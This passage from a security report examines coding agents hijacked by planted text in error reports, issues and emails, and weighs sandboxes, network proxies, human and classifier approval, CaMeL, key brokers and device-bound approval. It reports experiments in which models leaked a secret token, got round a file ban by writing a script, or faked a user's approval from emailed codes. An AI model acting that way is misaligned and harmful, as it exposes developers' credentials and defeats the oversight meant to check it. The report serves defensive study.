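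This kind of misuse leaves few of the traces just described. The agent may install nothing, and it sends the key only to the service the key is meant for. The service's log shows the right account, usually at the developer's normal IP address and during working hours. The remaining evidence is the action itself, such as a DNS change that nobody requested, and the agent's own log, which may show that the agent made the change after reading a passage in a report.

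A hijacked agent can misuse a key even if the key can't be copied. Some developers keep SSH keys on a hardware device that never releases them, but a device that signs every request from the computer will also sign requests from a hijacked agent. Devices that require a touch for each signature are safer if the developer notices an unexpected request.

An attacker who uses a key through a hijacked agent, without copying it, gets only what the agent does during the session and has to plan most of it before seeing the target's systems. A thief with a copied key can spend days looking around an account and deciding what to take. The attacker using an agent must also state the harmful action more or less openly in the planted text, so a well-trained model has a better chance of refusing it than of refusing a request to install a package. That disadvantage disappears if the agent first runs a program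 that keeps the attacker connected.

A response plan that treats every incident as a stolen key could replace all the keys and leave the altered DNS record in place.

### What nobody has counted

No dataset yet measures what share of real key thefts begin with a hijacked agent, and the main surveys have no category for such thefts. If the first sign of an attack is a login with a valid key, Mandiant would normally record stolen credentials as the way in. If the agent installed a malicious package, the case might count as a software supply-chain compromise. If the thief passed the access on to someone else, it might count as a prior compromise. Cases that involve a supplier could be recorded as third-party compromise.

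The categories in which Mandiant might have filed such a theft together made up 37% of the cases with a known way in. That is a very loose upper limit on the share of hijackings, which could be zero. Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Verizon's data end in late 2025 and Mandiant's on 31 December 2025, so neither covers the theft from Cline in February 2026 or Tenet's tests that June. The 2027 editions will be the first that could include many such cases, if investigators recognise them.

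The closest thing to a count is in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises a study of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches. About one in five, or roughly 120, reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The AI figures cover applications of every kind, including ones that hold no developer keys. Because the study included only organisations that had suffered breaches, the one-in-five figure can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary company.

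There is no estimate of how many agents on developers' own machines read text written by strangers, though scans of public repositories give some idea for build-server agents. There is also no count of real attempts to hijack coding agents, so nobody can calculate a success rate outside tests. Cases where a hijacked agent misuses a key without taking it are probably the most undercounted, because surveys of stolen credentials don't cover them.

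Incident investigators could start to fill the largest gap by also determining in each case whether a person, a program or an agent ran the first malicious command. To do this, they need the agent's session log, including the text the agent read just before the command. A company that deletes those logs after a few days, or never collects them from developers' machines, will usually have only the login as evidence.

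## How well sandboxes, approvals and short-lived keys work

Training, warnings and detectors make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but attackers have got past all of them. A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. Sandboxes restrict what its commands can reach, approval steps let someone refuse an action, and some keys are hard to copy or of little use once stolen.

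### Limits on files and commands

The operating system enforces a sandbox. When an agent runs a command, the system checks which files the command may open, regardless of why the model chose that command. The same limits apply to every program that the command starts, including a malicious package's setup script.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds. Even there, it can't edit the agent's settings, its hooks or the scripts that run when a command line opens. A malicious package therefore couldn't plant a hook for the next session. It also couldn't add an attacker's key to the authorised-keys file, which is normally outside the project.

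Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one. Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable, according to OpenAI.

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and any MCP servers on the developer's machine. Microsoft used this gap to obtain a key from a Claude workflow through the file-reading tool. Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or similar enclosure to isolate all of these components together.

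The sandbox also breaks some ordinary tools. Docker doesn't work inside it, most database clients can't connect, and on macOS git can't use SSH. Anthropic often suggests excluding the tool from the sandbox, but an excluded tool runs with the developer's full access. Claude Code may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and a rule that pre-approves the command also approves the rerun. Users can turn these reruns off.

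If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A company may therefore believe that every machine has a sandbox when some don't.

Restricting the software around a model can prevent many attacks, but the benefit depends on the model. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attack tasks in copies of real agent platforms stocked with fake credentials. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, a version with added defences. Part of that improvement came from removing features, such as loading plugins bundled with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, so the added defences made almost no difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect prompt injection worked better on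 the hardened version than on the original. These platforms run personal assistants, and many of the tasks used malicious plugins or altered memory, so the rates don't apply to attacks that use forged error reports.

### Limits on outgoing connections

An attacker can't use a stolen key until it leaves the machine. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic says the proxy checks each requested domain and prompts the user about new ones. The list of allowed domains starts empty.

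Codex is stricter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands on a developer's machine have no network access by default, and the agent has to ask before running one that needs it, so the command in Tenet's forged report couldn't have downloaded its package without approval. Even if the settings allowed access to the npm registry, the package couldn't have reported back to Tenet's server unless that server was also allowed.

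An attacker can get around a list of allowed domains by sending data to a site on the list. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak, since an attacker can have an account there too. The QUIETVAULT malware sent its stolen tokens to GitHub. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that planted text can similarly get an agent with permission to send email to write a plausible message containing the data. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the domain name a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

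Some traffic never passes through the proxy. Claude Code's web-fetching tool and MCP servers follow other rules, so an agent that can't reach an address from the command line might still send data there through a connected service.

Developers then have to approve each new source of packages or data, or do without it. OpenAI reduces this burden in the cloud version of Codex by splitting each task into two phases. Setup runs first, with network access and any secrets it needs to install the project's packages. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. If the agent reads text planted by an attacker, it has neither those secrets nor an ordinary way to send data out. This works for tasks whose packages are known in advance, but not for an agent that has to query a live database to find a fault.

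### Default settings

The table shows what a developer gets without changing any settings, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from October.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | No sandbox limit until the user turns the sandbox on | None |
| Key files | Readable by commands unless the user blocks them | Users can block chosen files |
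| Who approves risky actions | A classifier on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user on Enterprise plans unless an administrator changes it | The user |

By default, Codex relies mainly on the operating system to contain a hijacked model, while Claude Code relies mainly on an approval step. Each product offers both protections, so users can switch from one to the other or use both together.

### Human approval

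An approval prompt works only if the person reads it, recognises the danger and refuses. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when there is something substantial to read.

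Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, and about 5% refused when they had already seen 50 or more prompts.

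The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own keys were at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing human approval with its classifier. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late were working under the same conditions as the others.

Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. Of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven kinds of action. The figure was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools.

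Developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Those who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were more likely to do so (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. However, developers who inspected changes line by line approved fewer dangerous actions, including reading secrets, without review.

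Reading approval prompts carefully isn't enough if they don't show what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. The command in Tenet's report would likewise have looked to a developer like an ordinary package installation.

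Many users avoid permission prompts by approving whole classes of command in advance. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The study tested ConLeash, which limits "Always Allow" to a particular folder or resource instead of everything the agent's tool can do. This keeps the convenience of approving in advance while reducing the damage from a careless click.

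Asking for approval less often can also help if the remaining prompts cover the right actions. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless test tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so this measures how often people would be interrupted, not how carefully they would read the prompts. Two attacks succeeded in every version because the rules didn't require approval for them. In one, the agent split a large payment into small ones, and adding a limit on the total later stopped this. In the other, it wrote to its memory after claiming that a user had asked it to.

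### Approval by another model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether the agent's actions can run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and all tool outputs. A forged error report returned by a tool can therefore influence the decision only through the command the agent asks to run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, including searching credential stores for usable tokens, sending out internal data, and setting up lasting access, for example through SSH keys or scheduled jobs. Auto mode's classifier allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists, which wouldn't normally include a new package from an attacker.

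In Anthropic's tests, the classifier disrupted little useful work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and the agent could usually try another route. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. That mistake could matter with forged reports, because a developer who asks an agent to fix every open issue may seem to have authorised whatever the fix requires.

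The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the study of 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, then attacked the classifier with artificial examples. It missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the code repository.

Tests of planted text are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted these attacks almost completely by themselves, so the test barely measures what the classifier added. Other attacks can succeed against auto mode, as Johann Rehberger's did.

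The same test measured the equivalent feature in Codex more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with automatic review. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop, because Codex's review mode also keeps the sandbox on. OpenAI says the reviewer decides only on actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary and doesn't widen the agent's access to files or the network.

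### A banned file that the shell could still open

Users can also ban particular actions. Anthropic says these bans hold in every Claude Code mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a ban covers one tool but another tool can reach the same file.

The researchers asked agents running in Claude Code to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue, test the fix and push it to the project's repository. A forged passage in the issue claimed that the repository would accept the fix only with a report containing a secret token. The token was in a local settings file that Claude Code's file-reading tool wasn't allowed to open, but the agent also had a shell. An attack succeeded if the agent published the token along with its fix. The token was fake, and the repository was a private copy.

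A separate program wrote and refined the forged text in advance, and all ten models received the same version. Each model ran 50 times. Seven of the ten published the token at least once, despite a system prompt instruction not to act on instructions found in tool output. The Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable, and the more advanced GPT and Gemini models generally resisted better than the smaller ones. The Claude models never published the token.

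In one successful run, Gemini 3.6 Flash tried the banned tool and then an obvious shell command, and Claude Code blocked both. Gemini then wrote a short program that opened the file, and Claude Code let it run. A ban that recognises particular requests can't cover every program that could read a file, because an agent with a shell can write a new one.

Blocking the file at the operating-system level is more reliable because the block applies to any program the shell starts. Claude Code's sandbox, when on, adds the user's file bans to its own limits, which would probably have stopped this route, but Breckenridge and colleagues didn't test that. They also give no rate for the same attack without the ban, so it isn't clear how many attempts the ban prevented.

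A limit on outgoing connections wouldn't have helped much in this case, because the token left through the project's own repository, where the developer had asked the agent to push the fix.

### Approval that an agent can't forge

In two other experiments in the same study, the agent could approve its own actions. A cryptocurrency wallet service required an emailed code before raising an agent's spending limit. The agent could read the user's email, and a planted message got seven of the ten models to fetch the code and remove the limit at least once. Five models reset the user's Amazon password in a similar way. A developer whose agent can read email has the same problem with any service that confirms changes by emailed code.

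Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no better code or dialogue box can stop an agent from faking a person's approval if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls. The agent can run its own copy of the person's side of the exchange and answer yes. The service receives the same messages a real approval would produce, so it can't tell the two apart. The proof assumes the agent has taken over the whole computer, which goes further than the attacks in the experiments.

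A safe arrangement needs a device outside the agent's control. The device must have a protected link to the person, so that it can either show them something the agent can't read or receive an answer the agent can't fake. It also needs a similarly protected link to the service. Many familiar devices don't meet these requirements. An ordinary security key, for example, has no screen, so the person touching it has to trust the computer about what they are approving. An agent could wait until the developer expects to approve a login, then substitute a different request.

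Countersign is a research prototype that runs on phones and Ledger hardware wallets. The service sends the exact action to the device, which displays it. When the person confirms with a fingerprint or a button, a key inside the device signs the displayed text, and the service checks the signature before acting. A hijacked agent could make a request appear on the phone but couldn't approve it.

That conclusion comes from the design and the proof. Breckenridge and colleagues didn't repeat their attacks with Countersign in place, so there is no success rate with the defense to compare with the seven models in ten. Countersign protects only services that have been changed to require it. To protect the token in the settings file, a developer would have to move it into a separate service that the agent couldn't bypass. The person also still has to read each request, and someone who approves 97%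 of prompts on a computer may do the same on a phone.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

CaMeL, a design introduced in 2025, is meant to keep planted text from determining the agent's actions. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the data used in the call may go to that destination, given its source.

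For the debugging request at the start of this report, such a plan might fetch the error report, extract the name of the faulty file, open that file, propose a change and run the tests. A forged report could supply a misleading file name, but it couldn't add a step that installs a package. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the second model recognising an attack.

The same property makes the design awkward for debugging. Engineers often choose their next step based on the last error message, and the real fix may require a new package. A fixed plan would then fail or have to stop and ask the user, which brings back the problem of approvals. If the software instead let the first model rewrite the plan after reading the report, the report could influence the actions again.

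*Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that CaMeL can't strongly guarantee where information can flow, because it writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. Python's flexible types and error handling make programs hard to check before they run. The essay still recommends the design to companies that can't retrain a model, because its checks work from outside the model.

Simpler systems can use part of the idea. For example, OpenAI replaced the Codex project's issue-labelling agent with a model that can't run commands. This sacrificed little, because labelling never needed a shell. A stranger can still get an issue mislabelled, but the model has no shell it could use to reach a token. Claude Code's classifier applies the principle to approval, since the model that decides whether to approve an action doesn't read the untrusted text.

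### Keys that are harder to steal or misuse

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials in its environment, so it is safest to keep keys out of that environment. When a task needs a key, the key's design determines what a hijacked agent can do with it.

A key's scope determines what it can be used for. A token that can only read one repository is much less useful to a thief than one that can change fifty, and the same limit applies to a hijacked agent that uses the token without stealing it. But somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and a developer whose requests keep being refused may create a broader token to save time.

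Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen copy works, but an automated attack can use the copy within seconds, and a hijacked agent can misuse the original key for as long as it is valid.

A project can avoid storing long-lived keys on its build servers by using identity tokens. The build service issues each job a signed token that identifies its repository and workflow. A cloud provider or package registry checks the token and returns a temporary credential for that job. Cline now publishes this way. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who controls the right job can still get a credential.

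A broker uses a key on the agent's behalf without revealing it. Claude Code can do this for sandboxed commands:

1. The user names the key and the sites that may receive it.
2. Commands see a placeholder in place of the key.
3. A command sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to one of the named sites.

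A program that sends the placeholder to an attacker's server gives the attacker nothing useful. But to replace the placeholder with the real key, the proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic, a setting Anthropic still describes as experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks key files instead of substituting a placeholder, so tools that need those files stop working. If the user doesn't name particular sites for a key stored in an environment variable, the proxy supplies the key to every site the sandbox allows.

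A broker also can't determine why a command made a request. It will normally add the same GitHub token to a request that deletes a branch as to one that submits a bug fix. A broker could refuse certain requests as well as certain sites, but somebody would have to write those rules.

Malware can't copy a key bound to a device either, but a hijacked agent may still be able to use the device to sign something. The table compares how far each measure limits the two kinds of harm.

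| Measure | Copying the key | Misusing it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Possible, but the copy opens less | Limited to the same few actions |
| Short life | The copy soon stops working | Possible until the key expires |
| Identity token for each job | No permanent key to copy; the temporary one works until it expires | Possible for anyone who controls the job |
| Broker | Blocked, if commands can't reach the key another way | Possible on the permitted sites |
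| Key bound to a device | Blocked | Possible, unless the device asks for approval |
| Device with its own screen and button | Blocked | Blocked without approval, but the person has to read the request |

Only narrowly scoped keys and approval on a separate device do much against a hijacked agent that misuses a key without copying it elsewhere. They also demand the most from the developer, who has to set permissions for each task or check each request. Combining measures can address both copying and misuse. For example, keeping a narrowly scoped token in a broker keeps the agent from copying the token and limits what the agent can do with it.

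### Multiplying the layers

A theft takes several steps, so fairly weak defences can add up to a strong one. Suppose a company turns on Claude Code's sandbox, blocks access to its key files and allows only a few domains. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Step | With the sandbox | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the forged report | 50% | 50% |
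| The model obeys it | 20% | 20% |
| The harness lets the command run | 50% | 50% |
| The command finds a usable key | 20% | 80% |
| The key gets out | 10% | 100% |
| All five | 0.1% | 4% |

With the sandbox, the chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An attacker who sent 10,000 forged reports would steal about ten keys.

Suppose the sandbox fails to start on one machine in ten because a component is missing. Of the 10,000 reports, 9,000 go to protected machines and lead to nine thefts. The other 1,000 go to unprotected machines and lead to 40. The total is 49, almost five times what the company expected. More than four-fifths of the thefts come from the tenth of machines without a working sandbox.

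The company could miss this even if it measured each step accurately. Averaged over all its machines, a command would find a key 26% of the time and get data out 19% of the time. Using those averages in the multiplication gives about 25 thefts, half the real number. The estimate is too low because the machines where keys are easiest to find are also the ones where nothing blocks outgoing data.

Anthropic has a setting that stops Claude Code from starting if its sandbox can't run, which removes this shared failure. With the setting on, developers on Windows would have to use a Linux environment or a container, because the sandbox doesn't run on Windows itself.

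An attacker can also make both the model and the human reviewer fail by writing a convincing report. If the planted command looks like a sensible repair, the model is more likely to run it and a person is more likely to approve it. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier and the testers missed the same commands slightly more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910. With unrelated mistakes, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.
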